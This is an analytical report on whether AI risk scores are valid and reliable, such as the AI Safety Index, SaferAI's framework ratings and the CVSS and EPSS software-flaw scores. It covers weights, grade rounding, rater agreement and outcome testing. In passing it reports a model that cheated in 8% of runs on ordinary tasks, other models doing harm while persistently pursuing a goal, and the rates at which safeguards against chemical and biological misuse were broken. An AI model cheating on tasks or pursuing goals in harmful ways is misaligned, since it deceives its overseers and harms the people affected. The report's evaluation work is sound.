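# Can peer review, open evaluation and independent audit make AI risk scores credible?

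## What an AI risk score is and how one is built

An AI risk score is a number, letter grade or rank that represents how much danger an AI model, system or company poses, or how well it manages that danger. Nonprofit institutes, benchmarking firms and industry associations design and publish these scores, and are called "scorers" here. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, expect the scores to be used by regulators, investors, civil society organisations, and firms that build products on other companies' models. Few of these users can examine the technology themselves.

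A score saves readers work. To rate the safety policies of twelve AI companies, the same researchers went through more than 100 pages of policy and wrote more than 100,000 words of comments, but most readers will see only that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, got 34%. That figure depends on hundreds of judgements about what to look at, what counts as good and how much each thing matters. Anyone who relies on it also relies on those judgements, and needs some reason to think that together they track danger. Three possible reasons are peer review of the method, publication of the workings and independent audit.

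### What gets scored

The smallest thing that gets a risk score is a single software flaw. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams maintains the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a standard that rates a flaw from 0 to 10 by how easily an attacker could exploit it and how much damage would follow. Security teams apply it to AI software as they do to any other software. The forum warns that the basic score measures severity, not risk, because risk also depends on where the software runs and who is attacking it.

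The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched its Safety Index, which scores whole models, in *Toward a safer future* on 1 December 2026. The index combines four public evaluations with one of the company's own, which tests whether a model's refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques. The total reflects how well a model balances refusing harmful requests with answering harmless ones. This covers only a small part of the danger. The company calls the index a first step and also points to incidents in which models did harm while persistently pursuing a goal, which is a different failure from answering a question they should have refused. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives separate rates for each model, so a reader who wants one number has to decide how to combine them. In its November 2026 results for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, a single attempt had a 5.7% chance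 of breaking the safeguards against chemical misuse and a 6.2% chance of breaking those against biological misuse, and the model cheated in 8.0% of runs on ordinary tasks.

Once a developer connects a model to tools, data and users, a risk score can cover more than the model. The Cloud Security Alliance's *RiskRubric Scoring Methodology* (2026) covers models, AI agents and MCP servers, which connect models to outside tools and data. The alliance derives residual risk, the risk left after safeguards, from the impact and likelihood of an attack on the system and the rate at which attacks succeeded.

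Companies are harder to score because outsiders see mostly what the companies choose to publish. Two company scores are detailed enough to show how such a score is built from start to finish. The fourth edition of the *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026 by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, gives each of nine developers a letter grade for its general safety practices. The study by Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI covers only safety frameworks, which are companies' published policies for finding and limiting severe risks from their AI models. California's SB-53 now requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework.

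### Choosing indicators and companies

Building a risk score starts with a list of indicators, the items that someone will judge or measure. The AI Safety Index has 37 indicators in six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | tests for dangerous capabilities; outside testing before release |
| Current Harms | 9 | four sets of safety benchmarks; watermarking; military use |
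| Safety Frameworks | 4 | risk identification; risk governance |
| Existential Safety | 4 | strategy for extreme risks; monitoring of models in internal use |
| Governance & Accountability | 4 | company structure; whistleblowing policy |
| Information Sharing | 10 | publication of system prompts; incident reporting; stance on regulation |

Thirty-five of these carry over from the December 2025 edition. The two new ones, on major safety incidents and on military use, are both in Current Harms.

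Stelling and colleagues use 65 criteria under four headings: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. The criteria come from a proposal by Campos and colleagues, who adapted practices from nuclear power, aviation and other hazardous industries to AI. Campos also co-wrote the study, so the same person helped set the criteria and score companies against them. Each criterion has a checklist. One criterion requires a company to state the maximum risk it will accept in each area, for instance as economic damage from cyberattacks or deaths from biological weapons. The company may describe this limit in words.

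The choice of companies also matters. The Future of Life Institute picked developers by their place on a public leaderboard of model quality and their continued investment, and made sure to include at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. SaferAI's researchers took the twelve companies that had published a framework after promising one at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. Six others, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), had made the promise but not kept it. The SaferAI study gives these six no score, while the AI Safety Index counts a missing framework against a company and gives Mistral an F and Z.ai a D- in the domain that covers frameworks.

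### Evidence

The Future of Life Institute gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, research papers, benchmark results and press reports, and sent the companies a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied. Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not, and they took the last four places in the ranking. xAI had taken part the previous time and ranked fourth; this time it ranked seventh. This pattern is only weak evidence that not replying lowers a company's score, because companies with good practices have more reason to reply. But the survey is both a source of evidence and an indicator under Information Sharing, so not replying hurts a company's score in two ways. The institute concedes that it cannot easily tell secrecy from bad practice, and that it has to take official statements as true because it cannot check them.

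Stelling and colleagues read only the companies' frameworks. SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, had drawn on everything a company published, which favoured large companies with long publication lists. The narrower rule is fairer in that respect, but it gives a low score to a careful company with a thin policy document and a high score to a company that ignores its written promises. The researchers give the example of xAI, which released its model Grok 4 without a model card (the customary report on a model's tests and limits) although its framework promised to share evaluation results.

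### Rating on a common scale

The SaferAI study rates twelve companies on 65 criteria, giving each criterion a mark of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. Each of the resulting 780 marks comes with quotations and reasons. One researcher gave the first marks under three of the headings and a second did so for risk governance, then two more checked all the marks for consistency. Marks depend heavily on wording, so "we may consider" earns less than "we will". The upper steps of the scale describe "implementation" as complete or exemplary, but the researchers say they checked only whether a commitment is present, not whether it is any good. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) explained 100% as measures implemented in an exemplary fashion, which nobody can establish from a policy document.

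The Future of Life Institute asked seven outside experts, most of them professors of computer science or specialists in AI governance, to rate the companies. Its staff sorted the evidence into grading sheets. Reviewers graded the domains that matched their expertise, giving each company one letter per domain. The letters apply to whole domains, so the index contains no reviewer's grade for a narrower topic such as watermarking. The institute converts the letters to US grade points, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, to put them on a common scale.

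Two scales can assess the same subject but set different standards for a good score. For its Safety Frameworks domain, the institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence, but had its own panel assign the grades. Anthropic's framework earned a B- from that panel and 34% in the SaferAI study. Anthropic revised the framework between the two assessments, which may explain part of the gap, but most of it probably comes from the difference in standards. SaferAI's researchers describe their standard as aspirational, based on what a mature hazardous industry would do, and 34% was the highest score in their study.

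### Weights, sums and grades

A weight is the share of the total that a scorer assigns to an indicator or a group of indicators. With marks x₁ to xₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ that add up to one, the usual total is

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

Stelling and colleagues weighted the criteria by how much they thought each matters for managing risk, and published the weights. For a few criteria, a company can reach the same goal by either of two routes, and they use the higher of the two marks. The overall score is the average of the four headings, weighted equally, which anyone can check. Anthropic's 26, 21, 41 and 49% average 34.25%, which the study reports as 34%.

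The AI Safety Index has no fixed weights within its six domains. The Future of Life Institute lets each reviewer emphasize what they find most important, averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, and then averages the six domains. Two reviewers may therefore both give a company a D for governance, one because of its whistleblowing policy and the other because of its legal structure. The institute acknowledges a tension between this freedom and consistency across the panel. Weighting the domains equally is also a choice, though a less conspicuous one. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* describes another equally weighted grade, with every dimension scored from 0 to 100.

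The last step is converting the total into a grade, and the rounding rule can change the headline result. The nine totals and letters in the AI Safety Index fit a rule of rounding down, assuming the usual American values of 2.7 for a B-, 2.3 for a C+ and 0.7 for a D-. Anthropic's 2.66 is 0.04 short of a B-, and xAI's 0.65 is 0.05 short of a passing grade. OpenAI's 2.28 is 0.02 short of the C+ it held in December 2025, so its letter grade fell although its score may have barely changed. The institute found that three companies fail, one each from the United States, China and Europe. If it had rounded to the nearest letter, six of the nine companies would be one step higher and only Mistral would fail.

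### The results

| Company | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | SaferAI study |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | 34% |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | 20% |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | 21% |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | – |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | – |
| xAI | F (0.65) | 16% |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | – |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | – |
| G42 | – | 24% |
| Microsoft | – | 18% |
| Amazon | – | 18% |
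| NVIDIA | – | 16% |
| Magic | – | 11% |
| Naver | – | 10% |
| Cohere | – | 8% |

Both scorers give the whole industry low marks. In the AI Safety Index, the weakest domain is Existential Safety, where the best grade is a D+ and six companies fail. In the SaferAI study, the median is 18% and no company reaches 50% under any heading. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best provision that any of the twelve companies had adopted on each criterion. They take this as evidence that companies could score higher now.

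The ratings agree less on the order of the companies than on the general verdict. Meta scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind in the SaferAI study but clearly lower in the AI Safety Index. A third rating, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to scope, since Meta's framework contains more explicit commitments and the other two ratings also cover research and conduct. That seems right, and it means that none of the three can serve as a ranking of "safety" without an explanation of what the scorer was assessing. G42 came third in the SaferAI study, and Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped the company write its framework.

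Mistral has made a similar objection to the AI Safety Index. It told the news agency AFP that the framework does not suit how it develops models, according to an AFP report carried by NDTV, *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral releases models that users can download and modify. Its objection has some merit for an indicator such as the protection of safeguards against later retraining, but very little for whistleblowing policy.

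SaferAI changed its ratings both before and after the study. When Chow (2024) reported on the first set in *Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Says*, SaferAI was scoring companies out of 5, and a company needed more than 4 for "strong" risk management, according to *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*. SaferAI introduced the 65 criteria and the percentages in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute dates the latest update to July 2026, so the percentages in the table predate it. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its framework, from May 2025. Version 3 appeared in February 2026, after the assessment had closed, and the institute now urges Anthropic to reverse that version's retreat from earlier commitments to pause.

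### The case for trusting a score

A score's validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading it as a measure of its construct, the thing it is meant to measure, such as the chance of serious harm or the quality of a company's risk management. Its reliability is the degree to which different raters, or the same rater at another time, give the same score to the same evidence. A score can be reliable without being valid. For example, seven reviewers might agree perfectly about how open a company is without learning anything about how dangerous its models are.

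Peer review is critical reading of a method or report by experts who did not write it. The SaferAI study's internal checks do not meet this definition, although the study calls its scores "peer-reviewed among the authors". The AI Safety Index's panel does not meet it either, because its members grade companies and do not review the method. EuroSafeAI refers readers to peer-reviewed papers for its methodology. One of them presents a benchmark of socially harmful requests, but a favourable review of that benchmark would not by itself justify the equal weights in the overall grade.

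Disclosure means publishing a score's method, weights, evidence and item-level results. Stelling and colleagues publish all four. The Future of Life Institute publishes its method and evidence but keeps the individual reviewers' grades confidential.

An independent audit is an examination against stated criteria by an outside party with access to non-public evidence. Neither scorer had such access to the companies. Audits may soon become more common. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. These auditors would examine the developers, so the scores could still go unaudited.

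The argument for relying on a score that has all three safeguards runs as follows.

1. Peer reviewers catch faults in the method.
2. Disclosure lets outsiders recompute the score and contest it.
3. Auditors check the evidence that goes into it.
4. A score that survives all three measures risk.

Therefore users may rely on it.

The first three premises are claims about how well people do certain jobs, which experience can confirm or refute. The fourth is an inference that a score is a measurement because no one has detected an error in it. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company could earn a good mark on SaferAI's third-party auditing criterion and then hire auditors with too little expertise or independence. Referees might approve the criterion, outsiders might reproduce the total exactly, and an auditor might confirm that the policy contains the promise, but the mark would still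 show only that the promise is there. Stelling and colleagues write that closing the gap to the best current practice could make a substantial difference to safety "assuming Framework quality correlates with risk reduction".

A defender of the argument can answer that a competent referee would count the lack of evidence for that correlation as a fault in the method. On this reading, the fourth premise is nearly true by definition, and the argument depends mainly on the first. Referees would have to demand evidence that companies or models with better scores cause less harm, and the scorer would have to be able to supply it.

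## What it means for a risk score to be valid

A risk score is valid if it tracks danger. Nobody can check the score against the true amount of danger, because no instrument measures danger directly. Psychologists face the same difficulty with intelligence, and in 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed a way around it. According to *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026), a researcher using their method first writes down what theory or background knowledge implies about the construct being measured: what it should correlate with, what it should be distinct from, and how stable it should be across settings. Cronbach and Meehl called these predictions a "nomological network". Each prediction that comes true rules out some rival explanations of what the score measures, but no single confirmed prediction is enough to show that the score is valid.

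For a score of AI danger, the network might include the predictions that models with worse scores are involved in more serious incidents, and that a company's score stays the same when the company rewrites its policies without changing what it does.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that generative AI also needs this kind of indirect checking. They separate the broad idea behind a measurement, its explicit definition, the instrument and the resulting numbers, which helps to locate a dispute. Two people who disagree about a company's grade for "responsible development" may be using different definitions, in which case more data will not help them. They also insist that validity depends on purpose. A score may be good enough for comparing policy documents but useless for deciding which model a hospital should buy.

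### Danger, risk management and documentation

AI risk scores often conflate three constructs. Danger is how much serious harm a model, system or company is likely to cause. Risk management quality is how well a company finds and reduces hazards. Documentation quality is how fully and firmly it describes that work in public. The three should be related, since good risk management reduces danger and careful companies often document their work, but they can also change independently within one company.

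Larkfield is an invented AI developer. Its first model would have a 1% chance of causing serious harm in a year without safeguards, and its safeguards prevent 80% of that harm, which leaves a 0.2% chance. Larkfield then publishes a detailed safety framework that describes what its staff already do. Later it releases a far more capable model, which would have a 20% chance of causing serious harm without safeguards, and improves the safeguards so that they prevent 90% of that harm. Under commercial pressure, it then stops running the tests it promised in the framework.

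| Stage | Chance of serious harm in a year | Share of harm prevented | Mark for the framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, thin policy | 0.2% | 80% | 15% |
| Detailed framework, same practice | 0.2% | 80% | 50% |
| Far more capable model, better safeguards | 2% | 90% | 50% |
| Promised tests abandoned | 6% | 70% | 50% |

Anyone who read the framework mark as a measure of danger would see one large improvement and then no change, while the danger rose thirtyfold. The third stage matters most for leading companies. Larkfield manages risk better than before but is ten times as dangerous, because its model can do more. Similarly, Anthropic can have the best grade in the AI Safety Index and still pose more danger than a company with an F. The Future of Life Institute's own report describes Anthropic's Mythos as showing an unprecedented ability to find and exploit unknown software flaws.

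xAI has a history somewhat like Larkfield's. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), prepared for the July 2025 edition of its index, gave the company 5% for risk identification. The later SaferAI study gave it 22%. In between, xAI published a final framework without the specific capability thresholds in its draft, and Stelling and colleagues note that its model Grok 4 exceeded the draft thresholds on cyber evaluations. Thresholds belong under a different heading, so the higher mark may well be correct for what it covers, but it is very little evidence of whether xAI became safer.

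SaferAI's score is the easiest to classify of those described so far because it measures documentation. Stelling and colleagues defend a limited inference from documents to practice. They chose practices they think companies should document publicly, so a low score means that the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. A high score does not support the inference that a company manages risk adequately in practice.

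The AI Safety Index mixes all three constructs. Its Risk Assessment domain concentrates on tests companies have run, which are evidence about risk management. Current Harms includes model behaviour, and Information Sharing is mostly about disclosure. The index averages its six domains equally, so a company can offset a worse grade in Current Harms with a better one in Information Sharing. The institute calls stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice", after finding that reassuring messages from leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' conduct.

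### Coverage of the construct

*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes content validity as whether an evaluation covers everything it is meant to measure or only a part that is easy to measure. Safety benchmarks, standard sets of tests for harmful behaviour in models, mostly cover only the easy part. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that 170, or 81%, test only for risks that the designers defined in advance, for example with a fixed list of prompts meant to break a model's safeguards. Another 33 search for new forms of a problem that researchers already expect, such as new ways of attacking a model. Only two look for unforeseen behaviour. The researchers coded the benchmarks by hand and treat the counts as indicative.

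A benchmark for help with biological weapons is valid if it measures that and nothing else. But a scorer who adds up several such benchmarks and calls the total "safety" claims to cover risks that none of them can detect. SaferAI also scores companies on whether they look for unforeseen risks, though its criteria can show only whether a company promises to look. All twelve companies scored 10% or less on this.

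Benchmarks also leave out much of what safety engineers mean by "risk", which is how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Yu and colleagues found that 166 of the 210 benchmarks, or 79%, reduce safety to pass/fail rates, which may count an insult and a usable recipe for a poison as one failure each. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels.

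The researchers also show why a failure rate needs to be combined with how often people make the request. They multiply Claude 3 Haiku's failure rate on each type of request by that type's share of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The model refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content, so it failed about seven times as often on sexual content. Requests for sexual content are also far more common in WildChat (5.93% against 0.05%). By the researchers' formula, the model would fail on self-harm about once in 90,000 requests of all kinds and on sexual content about once in 110, or roughly 800 times as often. (The paper gives about 0.12% for sexual content, but its formula gives 0.9%.) These figures don't measure severity, and one failure on self-harm may matter more than many on sexual content.

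Company scores that use benchmarks as evidence, such as the AI Safety Index, which uses four sets of benchmarks, have the same gaps. A score can also include things that do not belong to the construct. One indicator in the index is whether a company endorsed the October 2025 Superintelligence Statement. That is relevant if the construct is the company's public stand on extreme risk, but it is hard to see how it could be evidence about the danger of the company's current models.

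### Agreement between raters

If two competent people read the same evidence and give very different marks, a company's score depends on who happened to rate it. Scorers can measure this by having raters work separately and comparing the results. *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (2026) makes such a comparison on a different subject, how AI can assist with tasks at work, with two Claude models as the raters. Their scores for the same 3,666 tasks had a correlation of 0.76, where 1 is perfect. Krippendorff's alpha, a stricter measure on which 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement, was 0.65.

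The correlation does not reflect a difference in strictness between the two models. One model's scores averaged 8.6 points higher than the other's, and on a typical task the two differed by 15.7 points. Removing the average difference raises alpha to 0.71, just above the paper's 0.7 threshold for acceptable reliability. If the scores are used only to rank companies, a uniformly stricter rater does little harm, as long as each rater rates every company. If they are converted to letter grades with fixed boundaries, the same strictness can determine which companies fail.

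This matters for the AI Safety Index, whose reviewers did not all grade every domain. Existential Safety may have received low grades because the industry is weakest there, or partly because reviewers who specialise in extreme risks grade more strictly. Individual grades could help separate these explanations, at least where a reviewer graded more than one domain, but the institute keeps them confidential.

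SaferAI's scores are public, but its raters did not work separately. Stelling and colleagues say they revised the scores until disagreements were minimal. This is a reasonable way to reach a final score, but it cannot show how far apart the raters would have been if they had not seen each other's scores. The researchers accept that reasonable evaluators might disagree about some passages. An outside group could test this with little effort by scoring two or three of the frameworks from the published checklists.

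There is a little evidence about whether scores are stable over time. The grading sheets for the July 2025 AI Safety Index use the same four headings and numbered criteria as the later SaferAI study. On risk identification, Anthropic went from 28% in the July sheet to 26% in the study, while Meta fell from 33% to 23%. On governance, Anthropic went from 48% in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) to 49% in the study, and Meta stayed at 15%. Three of these four scores barely moved. Meta's ten-point drop could have occurred because its framework changed or because the raters changed their minds, and only a second rating of an unchanged text would distinguish the two explanations.

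### Agreement between scorers

Convergent evidence for a score is agreement with other measures of the same construct. The scores for Google DeepMind and Meta seem to fail this test badly.

| Score | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| SaferAI study | 20% | 21% |
| AI Lab Watch | 20% | 5% |
| AI Safety Index, July 2025 | C- (1.76) | D (1.06) |
| AI Safety Index, July 2026 | C (2.01) | D+ (1.32) |

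The July 2025 grades from the Future of Life Institute are the closest in time to the available description of AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by Zach Stein-Perlman. Stein-Perlman (2025) collects actions that companies can take to improve safety and weights them by importance and by how much signal his criteria capture. He calls the scores and weights "largely judgment calls" and endorses his words more than his numbers. A reader commenting on *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, the post that announced the scorecard, asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. The question applies to any of these percentages. Google DeepMind has 20% from both SaferAI and AI Lab Watch, but the matching scores don't show agreement, because the two scales have different maximums and count different things.

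Meta's slight lead over Google DeepMind in SaferAI's ratings should not carry much weight. Based on the published marks for the four headings, the lead is about three-quarters of a point. The average criterion carries one sixty-fifth of the total, so raising one mark from 50% to 75% adds about 0.4 points. Two or three such increases for Google DeepMind would put it ahead. The more important question is why SaferAI scores the two companies almost equally while AI Lab Watch gives one four times the other's score.

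Stelling and colleagues attribute the gap to scope and conclude that the assessments "complement rather than contradict each other". As evidence, they note that Meta's framework sets out concrete threat scenarios, which earn it 41% for risk modelling, the highest mark of the twelve companies, while Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

The difference in scope probably explains most of the gap, but perhaps not all of it. The Safety Frameworks domain of the 2026 AI Safety Index has nearly the same scope as the SaferAI study and uses SaferAI's indicators, yet the institute's panel still put Google DeepMind ahead of Meta, giving them a C and a C- respectively. Both companies had published updated frameworks by then, so the panel may have been reading better texts from Google DeepMind. It may also have cared less about discretionary wording than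 SaferAI does.

If SaferAI is right that the scores measure different things, AI Lab Watch's 5% for Meta is no evidence against SaferAI's 21%. But then neither scorer's result confirms the other's when both put a company near the top. A scorer cannot count agreement as support and dismiss disagreement as a difference of subject. Comparing the scores could provide evidence if the scorer said beforehand how closely two related constructs should agree. For example, SaferAI might predict that companies with better frameworks usually do better on tests carried out before release, and state what result would count against this prediction.

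Agreement between scorers can mislead even when they aim to measure the same construct. Among the five companies that appear in both the SaferAI study and the 2026 AI Safety Index, the two rankings put nine of the ten pairs in the same order. Two random rankings of five companies would agree that well only about 4% of the time. However, the two scorers share some of their evidence, so if a company's documents make it look better than it is, both may overrate it.

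*Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2024) defines convergent validity as similarity to measurements from other, "already validated" instruments for the same concept. Each of these company scores would have to be compared with others whose validity is just as unsettled. Early thermometers also disagreed, and in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) describe how this led people to build better instruments and understand temperature better. They recommend combining several methods, since none is perfect. This is a good reason to want more than one scorer, but people comparing thermometers could put them all in the same water, while company scorers would have to agree on one construct and then measure it by different means to get the same benefit.

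Cronbach and Meehl also wanted discriminant evidence, which shows that a measure is distinct from things it is not supposed to measure. There is some evidence that the 2026 AI Safety Index measures something besides general openness, the obvious alternative explanation for a company's grade. OpenAI is second in the index and Meta is fourth of nine, but Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores what developers disclose, gave OpenAI no points for basic information about its models and put Meta in the bottom half. The evidence that the safety index's six domains are distinct from each other is weaker. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the three best grades in every domain. Good practices may occur together in the same companies, or a reviewer's general impression of a company may affect every grade they give it.

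### An index that plans its own tests

*Measuring What Matters* (Mushkani, 2025) comes close to a full plan for collecting this evidence. A shorter version of the paper is in the 2026 proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. The paper presents the AI Pluralism Index, which measures how far people affected by AI can shape its objectives, data practices, safeguards and deployment. The index does not measure risk directly, as Mushkani says, but its design is useful for risk scores.

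The index gives equal weight to four pillars, which are participatory governance, inclusivity and diversity, transparency, and accountability. Raters credit only practices that leave a public trace. For each release, Mushkani plans to have a sample of the evidence coded twice and to report how well the raters agree. He also states some expected correlations in advance, which form a small nomological network. For instance, the transparency pillar should correlate with outside transparency indices without overlapping them completely. To test the ranking's sensitivity, he would drop indicators or whole pillars, recompute the ranking, and report Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings put every pair of companies in the same order and −1 when they reverse every pair.

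The abstract lists rater agreement, correlations with other indices and sensitivity analysis as part of the work, but the paper gives no figures for any of them. According to the conclusion, reliability statistics and sensitivity analyses will accompany later releases. The paper therefore shows that a scorer can specify these tests, but not whether this index passes them.

Mushkani does give figures for missing evidence, and they are sobering. In the pilot, raters found evidence on about 40% of the indicators for OpenAI and 28% for Anthropic, and the median for all the companies and organisations was about 18%. He handles the unknown items in three ways: count them as 0, leave them out of the average, or count them as 1. The first and last of these give a lower and an upper bound. If C is the share of a pillar's indicators with evidence, then

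upper bound − lower bound = 1 − C.

With 40% coverage, the bounds are 0.60 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, and at the median coverage they are 0.82 apart.

The published ranking leaves out unknown items, which gives OpenAI 0.32 and Anthropic 0.20. Counting every undocumented practice as absent gives a lower bound for each score, and counting every one as perfect gives an upper bound. If coverage is about equal across the four pillars, the bounds are roughly 0.13 and 0.73 for OpenAI and 0.06 and 0.78 for Anthropic. Both assumptions are extreme, but Anthropic's range contains all of OpenAI's, so the evidence does not establish which company does better. Mushkani recommends the lower bound for buyers and safety-critical uses. This is cautious, but it makes the index a measure of documentation again.

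It is also unclear what counts as unknown. An unknown answer on a yes/no indicator is treated as a missing value, but the longer version of the paper assigns 0 on graded indicators when there is "no verifiable artifact". A missing document may therefore lower a company's average on graded indicators but be left out of the average on yes/no indicators. Double coding would not necessarily expose this, because two raters can agree perfectly while applying an inconsistent rule.

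The AI Safety Index and the SaferAI study could both show bounds on their scores. A company that did not answer the institute's survey would then get a wide range instead of a precise-looking 0.33 or 0.65, and readers could see how much of its low grade comes from missing answers.

### Prediction and effects of use

*Measurement Without Validity* also lists criterion validity, which is correlation with some outside standard, now or in the future. What a score should predict depends on what it is meant to measure. A higher danger score should predict more harm, while a better risk management score should predict less harm among companies whose models are about equally capable. Without that restriction, the companies with the most powerful models might look badly managed merely because more can go wrong.

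The psychologist Samuel Messick argued that the consequences of using a test are part of the case for or against its validity. They matter for risk scores because a company, unlike the water a thermometer measures, can read the criteria and rewrite its policy to score better. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that public assessment may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation, and Mushkani concedes that companies could game his index in the same way. His partial remedy, for indicators about public participation, is to require evidence of at least one completed cycle, in which outside input led to a decision and then to a change or a reasoned refusal. Under this rule, a company gets no credit for a promise alone or for good practices it keeps private.

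*Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) points out that a measure can also change what people take the construct to be. If regulators and investors judge safety by framework scores, companies will assign their safety staff to work on frameworks. Some of that work would be useful, because writing down who can stop a release may force a company to decide who can. But a company that copied its competitors' best clauses would raise its SaferAI score without running any more tests. Even if framework quality was correlated with safety practice before SaferAI published its criteria, it may not be afterwards, so a scorer would have to check again once companies have had time to respond.

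## Testing risk scores against what later happens

A scorer can check whether a score tracks danger by publishing it and later comparing it with the harm that followed. This is the strongest test, because nobody can adjust a score to fit events that have not happened yet. Misleading documents can make raters and scorers agree, but they are unlikely to be the reason companies with worse scores later cause more harm than companies with equally capable and popular models.

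Scores for the risk of severe harm from AI can rarely be tested against what later happens. Serious incidents are uncommon, few companies receive scores, and developers replace their models so often that a score may describe a model that is no longer in use when something goes wrong. A bad score can also lead a company to fix a dangerous fault, and if no accident follows, the score looks too harsh in hindsight. Nobody would want to wait for the worst outcomes to happen in order to test a score.

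### How many company-years a test needs

Suppose that companies with good scores have a 1% chance of a serious incident in a year and companies with bad scores have a 2% chance. A researcher who wants to detect this difference would usually accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference that does not exist (5% significance) and want an 80% chance of detecting one that does (80% power). The number of company-years needed in each group is then about

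n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two yearly chances, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the normal distribution that match the chosen significance and power. For 1% and 2%, n is about 2,300. The researcher would expect about 23 incidents in one group and 46 in the other.

The AI Safety Index covers nine companies, so each year provides nine company-years of outcomes to test its scores against. Publishing the index twice a year does not increase that number.

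| Yearly chance of an incident in the two groups | Company-years needed in each group | Years needed with nine companies |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 | 510 |
| 10% and 20% | 200 | 44 |
| 1% and 10% | 100 | 22 |
| 30% and 60% | 40 | 9 |

The formula is rough for the smaller groups, and all four rows are optimistic because they assume that the nine companies split evenly between good and bad scores and that each company-year is an independent trial. But a company with a careless culture this year will probably have one next year, and a new method of attack can affect several companies at once.

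A researcher can get more data by counting milder and more frequent events, or by scoring things smaller than companies. In software security, the second approach is possible on a very large scale.

### Two scores for software flaws

Researchers and vendors publish tens of thousands of new software flaws a year, and public records show which ones attackers later exploited. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) maintains two scores for these flaws, based on very different methods.

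To score a flaw with the older system, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a rater answers eight questions, such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network and whether a user must act for the attack to work. Each answer has a numerical value, and a public formula converts the eight values into the base score from 0 to 10, so anyone who has the answers can recompute the score. The formula rests on expert judgement, and critics cited in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) complain that it has no empirical or theoretical justification.

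The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. FIRST uses machine learning to fit it to records of past exploitation. The inputs include the vendor, the age of the flaw, words in its description, online mentions, published attack code and the CVSS answers. According to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), FIRST does not share the data, model or code behind EPSS, though an academic paper describes its general techniques and results.

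### How far CVSS raters disagree

Wunder and colleagues asked 196 people who use CVSS to rate four flaws each. For a flaw in the Chrome browser that an attacker exploits through a malicious download, about 70% said the attack comes over the network and 30% said it is local. For a flaw in Adobe Acrobat that a malicious document triggers, about 60% said local and 40% network. FIRST's own worked examples support the majority answer in both cases. For a flaw that gives an attacker complete control once the victim opens a file, answering "network" instead of "local" raises the base score from 7.8 to 8.8.

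Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated the same flaws again, and 68% gave a different severity rating than before. They had used CVSS for an average of 6.5 years, and the researchers found that errors depended more on the question than on the person answering. The study probably overstates everyday disagreement, since the researchers picked questions that experienced raters had told them were contentious, although they asked them about very common types of flaw. An earlier study by Holm and Afridi, which used an older version of CVSS and had participants rate a mostly random selection of flaws, found that 38% of ratings differed in severity from those in the US National Vulnerability Database.

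In the 2023 survey, 85% of users considered CVSS inconsistent, but 80% considered it useful. These opinions are compatible because a rough severity rating can help a team discuss a flaw even if it is too unreliable for deciding which of two similar flaws to fix first.

### How well each score predicts exploitation

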